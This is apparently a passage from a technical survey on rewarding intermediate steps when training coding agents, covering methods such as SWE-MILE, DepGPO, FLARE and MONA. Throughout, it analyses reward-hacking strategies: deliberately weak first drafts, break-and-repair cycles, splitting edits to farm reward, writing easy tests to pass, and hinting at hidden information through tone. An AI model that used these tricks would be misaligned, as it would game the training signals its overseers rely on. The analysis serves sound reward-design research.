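A model can exploit an improvement reward if training adds up the rewards and credits the total to every draft. The next table compares totals for four attempts that all end with a correct program.

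| Attempt | Scores | Last draft only | Sum of scores | Sum of changes | Sum of increases only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct throughout | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| The repair above | 0.75, 0.5, 1 | 1 | 2.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Breaks a correct program, then repairs it | 1, 0.5, 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Deliberately weak first draft | 0, 0.75, 1 | 1 | 1.75 | 1 | 1 |

A model can earn extra reward by breaking and then repairing a program only if the reward counts increases in score but doesn't penalize decreases. Writing a deliberately weak first draft earns extra reward under any improvement reward, whether or not it penalizes decreases. A reward based only on the final draft neither encourages nor discourages these tricks.

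One remedy is to count the first draft's score as an improvement on zero. The changes in score then telescope to the last draft's score, as in the potential-based rewards of Ng and colleagues. Another is to credit each draft only with its own change in score, so that the first draft earns nothing for leaving room for improvement.

Adding up the scores favours a correct first draft only if every attempt has the same number of drafts. If the dialogue stops at the first success, a correct first draft scores 1 while the three-draft repair scores 2.25, so the model would get a higher total by delaying the correct answer.

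### Improvement rewards in training

Cho, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models*, saw the weak-first-draft problem in practice. Their method, CoCoS, trains models of about a billion parameters to write two drafts. The model reads no test results between them, only a request to correct its code. If r₁ and r₂ are the shares of tests that the drafts pass, the reward for the whole attempt is

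(r₂ − r₁) + γ × r₁.

With γ = 0, the reward measures only the improvement from the first draft to the second, and training often raised it by making the first draft worse. The model did not learn to correct itself with γ = 1, where the reward depends only on the second draft. The team chose γ = 0.5.

That choice reduces the incentive to write a weak first draft but doesn't remove it, because the reward simplifies to r₂ − 0.5r₁. Two correct drafts earn 0.5, while a complete failure followed by a correct draft earns 1. Even so, first-draft accuracy did not collapse. On MBPP, a Qwen model trained this way solved 45.0% of problems with its first draft and 54.2% with its second, compared with 46.4% and 48.6% for a variant that trained only the second draft.

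One possible explanation is that small models tend to repeat their first draft. If both drafts have the same score r, the reward is 0.5r, so a better first draft raises the reward. A model that was better at revising would have more to gain from writing a poor first draft.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *MM-ReCoder* that rewarding only the final draft worked best for a model that reproduces charts by writing plotting code. Their general formula could also include the first draft's score and a bonus for improvement. But they first trained only the revisions, with all the revisions in a group following the same first draft. This shared starting point isolates the quality of the revision without an improvement bonus. A weak first draft also brings no benefit at this stage. They trained the model on both drafts afterwards.

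### Credit for later success

Some methods reward an early draft for what it leads to. Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, trained a 32-billion-parameter model to write GPU kernels, which are small programs that run on graphics processors. An incorrect kernel scores 0, and a correct one scores 0.3 plus its speed relative to a standard implementation. Each draft's reward is

its own score + 0.4 × the next score + 0.16 × the score after that, and so on.

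The team had first tried giving each draft only its own score, but this failed to reward slow or broken kernels that led to fast ones. Giving every draft the best score in the attempt ignored what each one contributed. The discounted sum is a compromise, though it measures how soon success followed a draft, not whether the draft helped. If a correct `second_largest` scored 1 and an incorrect one 0, the three drafts would receive 0.16, 0.40 and 1, so draft 2 would receive more than draft 1 despite being worse.

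Baronio and colleagues compared Kevin with the same base model trained on single drafts. With 16 attempts of eight drafts each, both models produced a correct kernel for 82% of 100 tasks. Kevin's best kernels averaged 1.10 times the speed of the standard implementation, compared with 0.85 for the single-draft model, but the latter was slightly better when each attempt had only one draft. Kevin's advantage may come from practice at revising as well as from its reward, and the team doesn't give results for the two reward schemes it rejected.

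*MusaCoder* (Cheng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes another kernel-writing system, which anchors the reward for an attempt to that attempt's first draft. The aim is to learn from later corrections without making first drafts worse or letting the model exploit the multi-turn reward.

*MURPHY* (2025) provides the closest comparison with a final-only reward. During training, the model writes eight first drafts, and each one that fails gets eight revisions based on its own test feedback. A draft's reward is the higher of its own score and the best score among its revisions. GRPO then compares drafts that had the same history. The final-only baseline, GRPO-MT, also trains on drafts with feedback, but gives every draft in a dialogue the last draft's reward.

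With up to three drafts at test time, MURPHY beat GRPO-MT, μCode and the untrained model on HumanEval and MBPP for all three base models. Its largest leads over the best of these alternatives, about six points, came with the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2.

The rule for passing credit back to earlier drafts made a large difference with OLMo 2. On HumanEval, that model reached 52.2% after three drafts with MURPHY's maximum rule, but only 41.9% with a rule that averages a draft's own score with the mean score of its revisions. The maximum rule had beaten the best competing method by 6.2 points, so the averaging rule did worse than that method. With a smaller Qwen model, the two rules were about one point apart.

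The maximum rule could encourage weak first drafts, because a faulty draft earns as much as a correct one if just one of its eight revisions fixes it. The faulty `second_largest` would earn 1 if one revision fixed it. If the other seven still passed three of the four tests, the averaging rule would give it about 0.77. But OLMo 2 showed no sign of this harm. Its first drafts solved 45.5% of HumanEval problems under the maximum rule and 37.4% under averaging.

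The tree can require 72 programs per training problem. Keeping only the groups of revisions with the most varied scores reduced the time per training step by 21% and lowered three-draft accuracy by less than a point. The system still had to write and test every program before deciding which groups to keep.

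## Running the tests after each edit in a repository

A contest solution is one short program, and a repair dialogue contains only a few drafts of it. An agent that fixes a bug in a repository works in much smaller steps. It often takes tens or hundreds of actions to search for the relevant code, open files, edit some of them and run commands before it submits the result.

Hidden tests then grade the final state of the repository. Fail-to-pass tests fail at the start and must pass after the fix. Pass-to-pass tests already pass and must keep passing. Suppose a library contains the faulty `second_largest` and a user reports a wrong answer for [5,3,4]. The test on that list is fail-to-pass, and the other three are pass-to-pass. The usual outcome reward requires every test to pass.

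### What a shared outcome rewards

With an outcome reward, every action in an attempt gets the same advantage, including actions that contributed nothing. In *Done, But Still Working*, Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026) measured how common such actions are by replaying about 6,000 recorded runs of eight open models and scoring the intermediate patches with the hidden tests.

In one common agent program, Qwen3.6-27B ran an average of 18 more commands after its own tests first passed. These commands accounted for 42% of the cost of the runs, and in more than 80% of the runs the model then submitted the patch it already had. An outcome reward would reinforce all of these commands whenever the patch was correct. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, edits made after the agent's tests had passed broke more correct patches than the number of faulty patches they repaired. An outcome reward penalises the edit that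 solved the task as much as the later edit that broke the patch.

Comparing many attempts corrects some of this. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes a model trained only on whether all hidden tests passed. After training, it wrote its own test or scratch file in 32.6% of attempts on a set of repository tasks, up from 14.3% before. Attempts that test the new behaviour catch more mistakes and so succeed more often, which gives testing a higher average advantage. But this takes many attempts and works best for habits that recur across tasks. It helps less in deciding which of four edits fixed a particular bug.

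### SWE-MILE: a second copy of the repository

The trainer can answer that question by running the hidden tests after each edit. *SWE-MILE* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) does this in a second sandbox, an isolated copy of the repository. Whenever an action changes the agent's files, the system repeats the action in the copy and runs the hidden tests there. The agent keeps working in the meantime and never sees the results.

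The results determine a potential:

Φ_tests = p − 0.1 × [b > 0] − 0.5 × b

Here p is the share of fail-to-pass tests that now pass, b is the share of pass-to-pass tests that now fail, and the bracket is 1 if any of them fail and 0 otherwise. Suppose an edit fixes one of two target tests and breaks 2 of 100 others. The potential rises from 0 to

0.5 − 0.1 − 0.01 = 0.39.

A later edit that repairs everything brings it to 1, a gain of 0.61.

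The fixed deduction of 0.1 is needed because a task usually has 10 to 100 times as many pass-to-pass tests as fail-to-pass tests. Without it, breaking two tests would lower the potential by only 0.01. Even with the deduction, the penalty for breaking tests is small. If `second_largest` simply returned the last number in the list, it would pass the target test and break two of the other three, for a potential of about 0.57. An edit that fixed every target test and broke every other test would still score 0.4.

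A second potential, Φ_files, measures whether the agent has found the relevant files. A file counts 0.2 once its path appears in search results and 1 once the agent has read its contents, and Φ_files is the average over all relevant files. Looking at a file again adds nothing. The full potential is

Φ = 0.05 × Φ_files + 0.2 × Φ_tests,

and each action earns the change in Φ that it causes.

Reading the right file often makes a later edit possible, so SWE-MILE also passes some credit backwards. An action receives its own change plus a fifth of the later changes, discounted by 10% for each action in between:

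credit = own change + 0.2 × (0.9 × next change + 0.81 × the one after, and so on).

The table works this through for an invented attempt with one relevant file.

| Action | Φ_files | Φ_tests | Change in Φ | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search that lists the file | 0.2 | 0 | +0.010 | +0.046 |
| Open the file | 1 | 0 | +0.040 | +0.072 |
| Edit that fixes one target test and breaks two others | 1 | 0.39 | +0.078 | +0.098 |
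| Run the project's own tests | 1 | 0.39 | 0 | +0.022 |
| Edit that repairs everything | 1 | 1 | +0.122 | +0.122 |

Training adds this credit to an ordinary outcome advantage, the attempt's result minus the average result of the other attempts at the task. If 4 of 16 attempts pass, each passing one gets +0.80 and each failing one −0.27. The credit in the table would raise the advantages of a passing attempt's actions to between 0.82 and 0.92. In a failing attempt, it would usually reduce the penalty on a useful edit without turning it into a reward.

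Like DAPO, SWE-MILE skips bug-fixing tasks on which all 16 attempts get the same result. Its step credit therefore provides no signal on tasks the model never solves, where partial progress would be most informative.

### What the extra test runs cost

Cui and colleagues timed 9,600 attempts at fixing bugs. An attempt averaged about 47 actions, during which the system ran the hidden tests about four times. Each run took 7.3 seconds, but nearly all of that time overlapped with the model's work. The tests delayed each attempt by an average of 2.07 seconds, compared with more than five minutes that the model spent generating text.

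Checking each edit takes much longer when the agent builds a whole repository from a written specification. One run of the tests took about five minutes, and an attempt needed about 27 runs, so half an hour of work by the agent required more than two hours of testing. The team used four extra sandboxes per attempt and let the tests continue while other attempts ran. They also ran the tests only once for each series of consecutive edits to the same files, and divided the change in test results equally among those edits.

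### Results

Cui and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B to fix bugs and tested it on SWE-bench Verified and on 731 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark. The figures are percentages of tasks solved, averaged over four attempts.

| Training | Verified | Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.6 | 30.8 |
| GRPO | 58.2 | 33.9 |
| GiGPO | 58.4 | 34.7 |
| GraphGPO | 59.9 | 35.1 |
| SWE-TRACE | 60.5 | 36.6 |
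| SWE-MILE | 63.8 | 39.3 |
| SWE-MILE without the test term | 60.7 | 35.8 |
| SWE-MILE without the file term | 62.0 | 38.0 |
| SWE-MILE without backward credit | 61.4 | 38.3 |
| SWE-MILE without either term | 59.4 | 34.7 |

The last row is a better baseline than GRPO because it keeps the rest of SWE-MILE's training setup. The step credit adds 4.4 points on Verified and 4.6 on Pro over that baseline. Removing only the test term lowers the scores by 3.1 and 3.5 points, more than removing any other single part.

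GiGPO and GraphGPO look for moments when different attempts reached the same state and compare what happened next. In this experiment, a state depended partly on how many hidden tests passed, so both methods also ran the tests midway. They gained much less from the tests than SWE-MILE did, perhaps because two attempts rarely reach the same state in a large repository. SWE-TRACE, which has a language model judge the agent's work, came closest to SWE-MILE.

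Two features of the experiment make the gain less certain. The team reported the best of several checkpoints from each run, and gave no spread across training runs. The baseline without step credit also had a slightly different outcome reward. When an attempt ran out of turns but its final state passed the tests, SWE-MILE gave less reward the earlier the repository had become correct. If the repository became correct at action 100 of 200, the reward was 0.5, whereas the baseline gave 0.6 to all such attempts. SWE-MILE therefore discouraged needless work in a second way, which may partly explain why its attempts averaged 82 turns on Verified and the baseline's averaged 116.

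For whole repositories, the team trained the larger Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Its score on the 50 tasks of Doc2Repo was 48.4 before training, 51.3 with GRPO and 54.7 with SWE-MILE. On the 104 tasks of NL2Repo-Bench, its scores were 25.7, 28.0 and 33.1. The team did not test the step credit separately for this kind of task.

These scores come from comparisons of ways to train fairly small models, and they are far below the state of the art. *SLR-Eval* (2026) reports that the best agents had reached 97% on SWE-bench Verified by September 2026.

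### Whether an agent could game the potential

Cui and colleagues argue that rewarding changes in a potential, Φ, naturally prevents reward hacking. When the reward is simply the change in Φ, breaking a test and then repairing it earns nothing overall, but SWE-MILE's reward differs from this in several ways.

Backward credit is one departure from the conditions under which the guarantee of Ng and colleagues applies, because it lets a cycle that returns Φ to its starting value earn a reward. Suppose the first action of an attempt lowers Φ by 0.1 and the second restores it. The plain changes in Φ cancel. With backward credit, the first action gets −0.1 + 0.018 = −0.082 and the second gets +0.1, so the cycle earns 0.018. The harmful action still has negative credit, so training should still discourage it.

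The same rule can discourage good work. To rename a function, an agent may have to change its definition in one edit and the code that calls it in the next. If 40 of 100 tests fail between the two edits, the first edit loses 0.06 and regains only 0.011 through backward credit. Under the original theory, an action's value includes everything that follows it, so later gains would fully offset a temporary loss.

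SWE-MILE also lets the potential end above zero. A failed attempt that fixed one of two target tests without breaking anything keeps 0.1 from the test term, while one that fixed nothing keeps 0. True shaping would give both attempts the same total, so SWE-MILE in effect adds a small amount of partial test credit to the step rewards.

The largest departure is in whole-repository tasks, where the potential is the number of tests passed. SWE-MILE limits the change from one action to between −6 and +3 tests, then multiplies it by 0.1. The limit is meant to keep rewards on a reasonable scale, but it favours small steps:

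| Behaviour | Reward |
|---|---|
| One edit makes 12 tests pass | 0.3 |
| Four edits make 3 tests pass each | 1.2 |
| One edit breaks 12 tests, then four edits repair 3 each | −0.6 + 1.2 = 0.6 |

In the last row, the agent ends where it started but has gained 0.6, like the bicycle riding in circles. The trained model shows no sign of having learned this. Its attempts on NL2Repo-Bench averaged 90 turns, compared with 124 after GRPO, and an agent that split its edits to collect rewards would probably take more turns. Testing consecutive edits to the same files only once may also have limited the benefit of splitting them.

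The file term takes its list of relevant files from the dataset's annotations or from the files changed in the reference patch. If the reference patch changes `second_largest` itself, an agent that corrects the result in another module gets no credit for reading that module. An agent also loses nothing by opening irrelevant files, so it would earn the full amount by opening every file in the repository. The term's small weight of 0.05 limits both effects.

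All of this assumes that the tests give the same results each time. If a flaky test fails after a harmless edit, SWE-MILE treats the edit as harmful.

### Scoring the states that the agent chose to test

*CodeLift* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) runs the hidden tests less often, only when the agent has just run tests of its own, because the agent may then be checking whether its work is ready to submit. This added an average of 2.35 patch evaluations per attempt.

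They score each state with a new form of partial credit because training collapsed when the reward was the plain share of tests passed. Pass-to-pass tests dominated that share, so the average penalty for breaking something was 3.7 times the average reward for making progress. More than half of the positive advantages went to patches that left the share of passing tests unchanged.

CodeLift first groups tests that had identical results across all the final patches for a task. It then weights each group by the share of patches that fail it, counting patches with the same results once. In the earlier group of ten drafts of `second_largest`, two passed everything, seven passed only the three easy tests and one passed nothing. The easy tests together get a weight of 1/3 and the hard test 2/3. A draft that passes only the easy tests therefore scores 0.33, below the average of 0.43.

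The advantage for a stretch of actions is the score of the state it ends in minus the average final score of the other attempts. Suppose a state scores 0.9, a later edit lowers the score to 0.7, and the other attempts' final scores average 0.5. The work up to the first state gets +0.4, and the harmful edit still gets +0.2. SWE-MILE would give that edit negative step credit because it rewards the change in score rather than the score itself.

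Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B with each version of the reward. The figures are pass@1 percentages, and those for Pro cover only its 266 Python tasks.

| Reward | Verified | Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 34.6 | 16.5 |
| CodeLift's score for the final patch only | 35.8 | 19.9 |
| CodeLift's score with intermediate states | 38.3 | 20.2 |

Scoring the intermediate states added 2.5 points on Verified but only 0.3 on Pro. With a simpler scoring rule, it added 1.1 points on Verified and 2.4 on Pro. Each setting had one training run, so the existence of a benefit is better supported than its size.

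Hidden tests can also guide the agent during the attempt. In *ExecCritic* (2026), the agent reads the output, but not the code, of one hidden fail-to-pass test between rounds of repair. A patch that passes all the official tests receives a reward of 1.5 if it was the first one submitted and 1.0 if it came later, so the agent gains nothing by starting with a weak patch. Only the last patch is rewarded, so the intermediate test runs inform the agent but don't assign credit to earlier patches.

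### DepGPO: tracing back from the final checks

Credit assignment can also do without intermediate tests. Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Where It Matters*, introduce DepGPO, which tests only the final state but records which files each command reads and writes. It also records what the final checks read, then works backwards:

1. A command that writes to files gets credit for the share of its lines that reach the final checks. A line counts if it survives in a file that the checks read, or if a later command uses its file to produce such a file.
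2. A command that only reads gets credit if a later command reuses something it printed, such as a path. The credit halves with each link between the reading command and the useful write.
3. DepGPO subtracts the lowest credit in the attempt from every step's credit and rescales the results to average 1. It multiplies the attempt's advantage by these factors, with an adjustment for the length of each step.

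In one successful attempt, the agent wrote a calendar file, deleted it and wrote it again. The deleted version got no credit and the final version got full credit. In another attempt, a script printed the number 63841 and got a credit of 0.5, the next command wrote that number to the answer file and got 1, and a third command displayed the file and got 0.

The number was wrong, so that attempt had an advantage of −0.58. If the attempt had contained only these three commands, with equally long responses, the commands would have received −0.58, −1.16 and 0. The largest penalty goes to the command that copied the number rather than the script that calculated it. DepGPO measures whether a command affected the result, and uses the final outcome to determine whether it helped or hurt.

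Li and colleagues tested the method on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks. SETA and TMAX are collections of training tasks. "Before" refers to a model that had already learned from example attempts. The figures are percentages of attempts that succeeded.

| Model and training tasks | Before | GRPO | DepGPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, SETA | 15.3 | 11.1 | 25.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, TMAX | 14.0 | 14.9 | 20.5 |
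| Qwen3.6-27B, SETA | 25.9 | 25.1 | 37.8 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, TMAX | 23.5 | 23.8 | 35.1 |

DepGPO's gains over GRPO are large partly because GRPO achieved so little. In the first row, GRPO made the model worse, and training had almost stopped by the end, with no gradient in 43 of the last 45 updates. DepGPO's lead over the strongest alternative in each row is smaller, between 3 and 10 points.

Another test in the same setting measured how much tracing contributed by giving full credit to every command that wrote something, whether or not its output reached the final checks. The score was 18.7%, so more than half of the gain over GRPO remained without tracing writes to the checks.

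DepGPO adds only about 7% to the time of each training update, and it can't introduce a reward for breaking and repairing tests because it never changes the sign of an attempt's advantage. For the same reason, it provides no signal when every attempt at a task fails. It may also distinguish less well between edits in a bug-fixing task. If one edit fixes `second_largest` and a later edit elsewhere in the same file breaks another function, both edits survive in a file that the tests read. DepGPO would penalise both, while running the tests after each edit would show which one broke the function.

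## Reproduction tests and learned judges as step rewards for agents

Running the hidden tests after each edit grades only the actions that change the code. An agent often searches, reads and plans for many steps before its first edit, and the test results stay the same throughout. A trainer can reward some of this work by checking a test the agent writes to reproduce the bug. For the rest, such as a search or a plan, trainers usually have a second model judge what the agent did.

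### Reproduction tests as a milestone

A reproduction test fails on the code with the reported bug and passes on the repaired code. In the running example, it could assert that `second_largest([5,3,4])` returns 4. An agent can write this test before it knows how to fix line 3. A valid test is evidence that the agent has understood the report and found the right function.

*SWT-Bench* (Mündler, Müller and colleagues, 2024) turns real GitHub issues into a benchmark for writing reproduction tests. The checker runs the agent's tests on the old code, then again after applying the fix that the project's developers accepted. At least one test must go from failing to passing, and none may fail on the repaired code.

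The agent can run the first check itself, but failure on the old code is weak evidence that a test is valid, since a test with a syntax error also fails. GPT-4, running in the agent program SWE-agent, wrote a failing test for 48.2% of 276 issues but a valid set of tests for only 15.9%. Telling it to run its tests before submitting them raised the share of issues with a valid set to 18.5%.

Newer models do much better. In *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* (2026), GPT-5-mini wrote a valid test for 72.7% of 433 issues when it wrote the test and the fix together, although these issues were selected differently. The success rate also depends on what counts as a valid test. *REAgent* (2026) also requires the agent's regression tests, which check behaviour that should not change, to pass throughout. By that standard, asking a model directly for tests succeeded 13% of the time, and REAgent's more structured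 method succeeded 23% to 46% of the time.

A bonus for a valid reproduction test would provide a training signal even on bugs that the model never fixes. If all eight attempts at a bug fail but three contain a valid test, GRPO gives those three an advantage of +1.29 and the other five −0.77, whatever the size of the bonus. With an outcome reward alone, all eight would get an advantage of zero.

### Valid tests that do not help

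Whether such a bonus leads to better fixes depends on what the tests rule out. Suppose the agent misreads the report and thinks the function should return the second number in the list. It then writes `return xs[1]`, which returns 3 for [5,3,4]. All three tests below fail on the original program, as a reproduction test should.

| Test for [5,3,4] | Original (returns 5) | Correct fix (returns 4) | Wrong fix (returns 3) | Kind |
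|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result equals 4 | Fail | Pass | Fail | Rigorous |
| Result is not 5 | Fail | Pass | Pass | Lax |
| Result equals 3 | Fail | Fail | Pass | Misaligned |

The names come from *Beyond Fail-to-Pass*. The rigorous and lax tests are both valid by the definition of Mündler and colleagues. To tell them apart, a language model alters the reference fix to produce patches that look plausible but are meant to leave the bug in place. A test's laxity rate is

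patches that pass the agent's test but fail the official one / all altered patches.

The team called a valid test lax if its rate was at or above the median of 20.2%, so half of the valid tests are lax by definition. They then gave tests from four generators to an agent running GPT-5-mini and compared its results on the same issues with and without the tests.

| Kind of test | Cases | Bugs fixed without the test (%) | Bugs fixed with it (%) |
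|---|---|---|---|
| Rigorous | 552 | 67.3 | 75.8 |
| Lax | 552 | 69.5 | 69.5 |
| Misaligned | 474 | 44.5 | 40.9 |

Only the rigorous tests helped the agent with the fix. A bonus for any valid test would reward the lax ones just as much.

Tests that agents choose to write during a repair may matter even less. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) analysed runs of six models from late 2025 on SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.2 wrote new test files for 2.4% of the tasks and solved 71.8%, while Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them for 97.6% and solved 63.4%. The files contained more print statements than assertions, by about four to one for Claude Opus 4.5. Print statements can help an agent understand the code, but they don't check the values they print, so a trainer cannot validate them as reproduction tests.

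The team then asked GPT-5.2 to write test files. It did so for another 93% of the tasks but still solved 359 of 500, solving 27 it had failed before and failing 27 it had solved. When told not to write test files, Kimi K2 Thinking used 49% fewer input tokens and solved 13 fewer tasks. The change in solved tasks was not statistically significant for any of the four models tested, though a loss of six percentage points for Kimi is still consistent with the data. Rewarding an agent just for writing a test would probably teach it a habit that has little effect on success.

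Generated tests have been more useful for choosing among finished patches. Mündler and colleagues had SWE-agent write both patches and tests, and discarded patches that its tests did not support. Of the remaining patches, 47.8% were correct, more than twice the share before filtering. But the filter kept only 20% of the correct patches.

### Agents graded on their own tests

An agent that earns a reward for passing its own tests has a reason to write easy ones. The Google DeepMind team behind *MONA* built an experiment around this problem. Gemini 1.5 Flash first wrote ten tests for a short Python problem, then wrote a program to pass them. A fixed copy of the same model scored each test for whether its input was valid and its expected answer correct. It did not score coverage, meaning how much of the problem the tests examined. Apart from minor terms for formatting and crashes, the total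 reward was

0.1 × test score + share of its own tests passed − 0.002 × characters of code.

The three easy tests of `second_largest` show the loophole, because all three are correct but `return 2` passes them. The length penalty typically took between 0.2 and 1.0 off the reward, which makes this trick more attractive.

The team compared two ways of training on these rewards, with ten runs of each. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the tests with the reward that the program earns later, while MONA does not, so a MONA agent gains no reward by writing tests that make the next step easier. Under ordinary training, the agent learned to write correct tests that all had the same answer, and then write programs that exploited them. It earned a higher measured reward than the MONA agent but did worse on held-out trusted tests.

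The experiment shows that a model can learn to act on the incentive, but not how often this happens in practice. The team had told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve. MONA also doesn't stop the agent from hard-coding the expected outputs of its tests, because the agent can do that in a single step.

The protection depends on how the trainer judges the first step. In a separate experiment, an agent summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. When the trainer scored the summary by letting a frozen model finish the task, a method similar to completion labelling, the agent learned to hint at the nationality through the summary's tone.

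An independent check of correctness was not enough in the coding experiment, so validating the tests independently may not be enough either. A trainer with a reference solution could also run each test on wrong programs and reward only tests that reject them. If the program's reward depended on hidden tests, the agent would no longer gain directly from writing easy tests.

An agent's tests and fixes can go wrong together even without this incentive. When GPT-5-mini wrote both in *Beyond Fail-to-Pass*, 38% of its fixes and 28% of its tests were wrong. If the errors were independent, both would be wrong on 10.6% of the issues, but both were wrong on 19.9%. A shared misreading, like the one behind `return xs[1]`, would produce this pattern, but so would hard issues. For another 80 issues, the test was valid but too lax to reject the agent's own faulty fix.

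The same paper proposes a remedy called CoHarden, which has the agent write the test before it attempts a fix. CoHarden then makes up to 12 altered versions of the current fix and runs them against both the new test and the previous one. If more than 20% of them pass the new test but fail the previous one, the agent must revise the test, for up to five rounds. CoHarden raised the share of bugs fixed from 61.4% to 69.4% without any training.

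Removing the revision rounds produced more valid tests (82.6% of issues instead of 78.9%) but fewer fixed bugs (61.0%). A reward for valid tests alone would therefore have favoured the version that fixed fewer bugs.

### FLARE: diagnosing a failure backwards

No test can show whether an agent searched in the right place or left a step out of its plan. *FLARE* (2026) trains a 4-billion-parameter model to judge such actions. The model rates each action's severity as safe, trivial or critical. If it finds a problem, it also names one or more of 16 error types and explains what went wrong.

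Some of the judge's training labels come from failed attempts. A diagnostic model compares the agent's patch with the reference fix, reads the failing tests, and works backwards to the earliest action that introduced the mistake. For example, an agent might search for `second_largest`, open a similar function in another module, edit it and submit. The failure shows up only in the final tests, but the diagnosis should trace it to the choice of file and treat the edit as a consequence of that choice. The judge will not see the reference fix or later actions, so another pass rewrites each explanation to use only what was visible when the agent acted.

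Other labels come from successful attempts. FLARE inserts an error at an important point, such as the plan or a key edit, and runs the agent several times from there. If p is the share of these runs that still solve the task, the error is

- critical if p ≤ θ
- trivial if p > θ

where θ is a fixed threshold. The method resembles a completion label, except that FLARE already knows which action is wrong and uses the runs only to measure the damage.

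Three human experts and GPT-5 checked 608 diagnoses and found the wrong severity in 6.1% of them. Of the "critical" verdicts, 8.6% were false alarms. The reviewers saw only the task and the actions so far, so they could not confirm that a blamed action had caused the eventual failure.

For reinforcement learning, FLARE converts each verdict into a number. The weight of a severity level comes from how often runs fail after an action of that kind. If half of all runs fail, but three-quarters fail after a critical action, the weight is

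(0.75 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.5.

The penalty for an error also depends on its type and grows if the error recurs. Later actions count more, and frequently repeated actions count less. FLARE averages these scores over the attempt and adds the average to the binary outcome reward. Every token in the attempt then gets the same advantage, so training does not credit actions individually, even though the judge grades each one.

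The table compares the percentage of tasks solved with this reward and with the outcome reward alone. Both runs used the same starting model, data source and number of attempts.

| Benchmark | Outcome reward | With FLARE |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 57.40 | 60.20 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 27.63 | 31.60 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 42.00 | 44.67 |
| SWE-Compass | 24.05 | 28.50 |
| Average | 37.77 | 41.24 |

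Scores improved on all four benchmarks, and the average rose by 3.47 points, a relative gain of 9.19%. The results don't include the spread across training runs or show that judging each action was necessary, since a single score for the whole attempt might have worked as well.

FLARE's score for an attempt is informative but unreliable. A random passing attempt scored higher than a random failing one 75.7% of the time. Because the score is an average, harmless extra actions can also dilute the penalty for a bad one, much as comment lines did in Dai and colleagues' experiments.

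The judge can also advise an agent while it works. On tasks that agents had failed once, they succeeded 14.1% of the time with its feedback, compared with 7.8% when they started again. The feedback helped most with missing validation and missed searches, which hidden tests cannot locate. *FLARE* notes that SWE-PRM, an earlier system by Gandhi and colleagues (2025), also gives feedback during the attempt based on a list of error types.

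### SWE-TRACE: ranking whole attempts

*SWE-TRACE* (Han, Xie and colleagues, 2026) trains its judge on comparisons between pairs of whole attempts. For each task, a language model writes a rubric that covers which files the agent should change, what kind of edit it should make and how many steps are reasonable. In some pairs, one attempt passed the tests and the other failed. In the rest, MiniMax 2.5 picked the better attempt according to the rubric.

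Han and colleagues call the judge a process reward model, but during reinforcement learning it gives each finished attempt a single score s between 0 and 1. The reward is

- (1 − γ) × s if the attempt fails the tests
- γ + (1 − γ) × s if it passes

with γ between 0.5 and 1. If γ is 0.7, a failing attempt earns at most 0.3 and a passing one at least 0.7, so the judge can never rank a failure above a success. FLARE's sum has no such guarantee.

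Compared with training on test results alone, training with the judge raised the score on SWE-bench Verified from 36.2% to 38.9% for a 4-billion-parameter model, and from 61.1% to 63.5% for a 30-billion-parameter one. Each gain is equivalent to solving 12 to 14 more tasks. Both models also used about 10% fewer tokens per issue.

The judge scores individual actions only at test time, when it picks the agent's next action from several candidates. This raised the larger model's score from 63.5% to 71.2%. Choosing among several complete attempts reached 69.9% and required executing three times as many actions in the repository.

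### Coverage, cost and error

| Signal | What it grades | Cost | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests after each edit | Edits | A working copy of the repository and a test run per edit | Behaviour that the tests do not check |
| Reproduction test | The agent's own test | Two short test runs, and more to detect lax tests | Lax tests |
| *FLARE* judge | Every action | A call to a small model per action, plus the labelling | Misdiagnosis, or an error type missing from the list |
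| *SWE-TRACE* judge, in training | Finished attempts | A rubric per task and a score per attempt | A rubric that expects one particular fix |

Judges cover more kinds of action than tests do, but the resources the two require are hard to compare. In its test-time experiments, *FLARE* counts the tokens the agent writes but not those the judge reads and writes. For tests, most of the work may be preparing to run them, because each repository needs a container with all its dependencies, and many projects do not build reliably.

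*SWE-World* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026) replaces containers with language models trained on records of real runs to predict the output of a command or a set of tests. These models are given the reference fix, which is hidden from the agent. A 32-billion-parameter agent reached 52.0% on SWE-bench Verified after learning from example attempts, and 55.0% after reinforcement learning on predicted results. This method makes test feedback easier to set up, but the predictions can be wrong in the same way as a judge's opinion.

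*R2E-Gym* (2025) used tests and a judge together to choose among candidate patches. An agent wrote and ran the tests, while the judge scored patches without running any code. The combination solved 51% of SWE-bench Verified, while Han and colleagues list R2E-Gym's 32-billion-parameter model at 34.4% with one attempt per task. Part of that difference comes from having more attempts to choose from, but *R2E-Gym* also reports that the two kinds of scorer have complementary strengths.

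## How step labels fail when tests are sparse, wrong or flaky

Nearly all the step labels described so far depend on tests, so errors in the tests carry over to the labels. Some labelling rules amplify these errors.

### Four faults

| Fault | Example for `second_largest` | What happens | Does rerunning help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tests miss wrong behaviour | The suite lacks [5,3,4] | The faulty program passes | No |
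| A test rejects correct programs | A test expects 3 for [5,5,3], though the task allows only distinct integers | The corrected program fails | No |
| A test varies between runs | A test compares the result for a random list with `sorted(set(xs))[-2]` | The corrected program fails only when the largest number appears twice | Yes |
| The environment changes | A test downloads its lists from a web page that has since moved | Every program fails | Not until someone restores the page |

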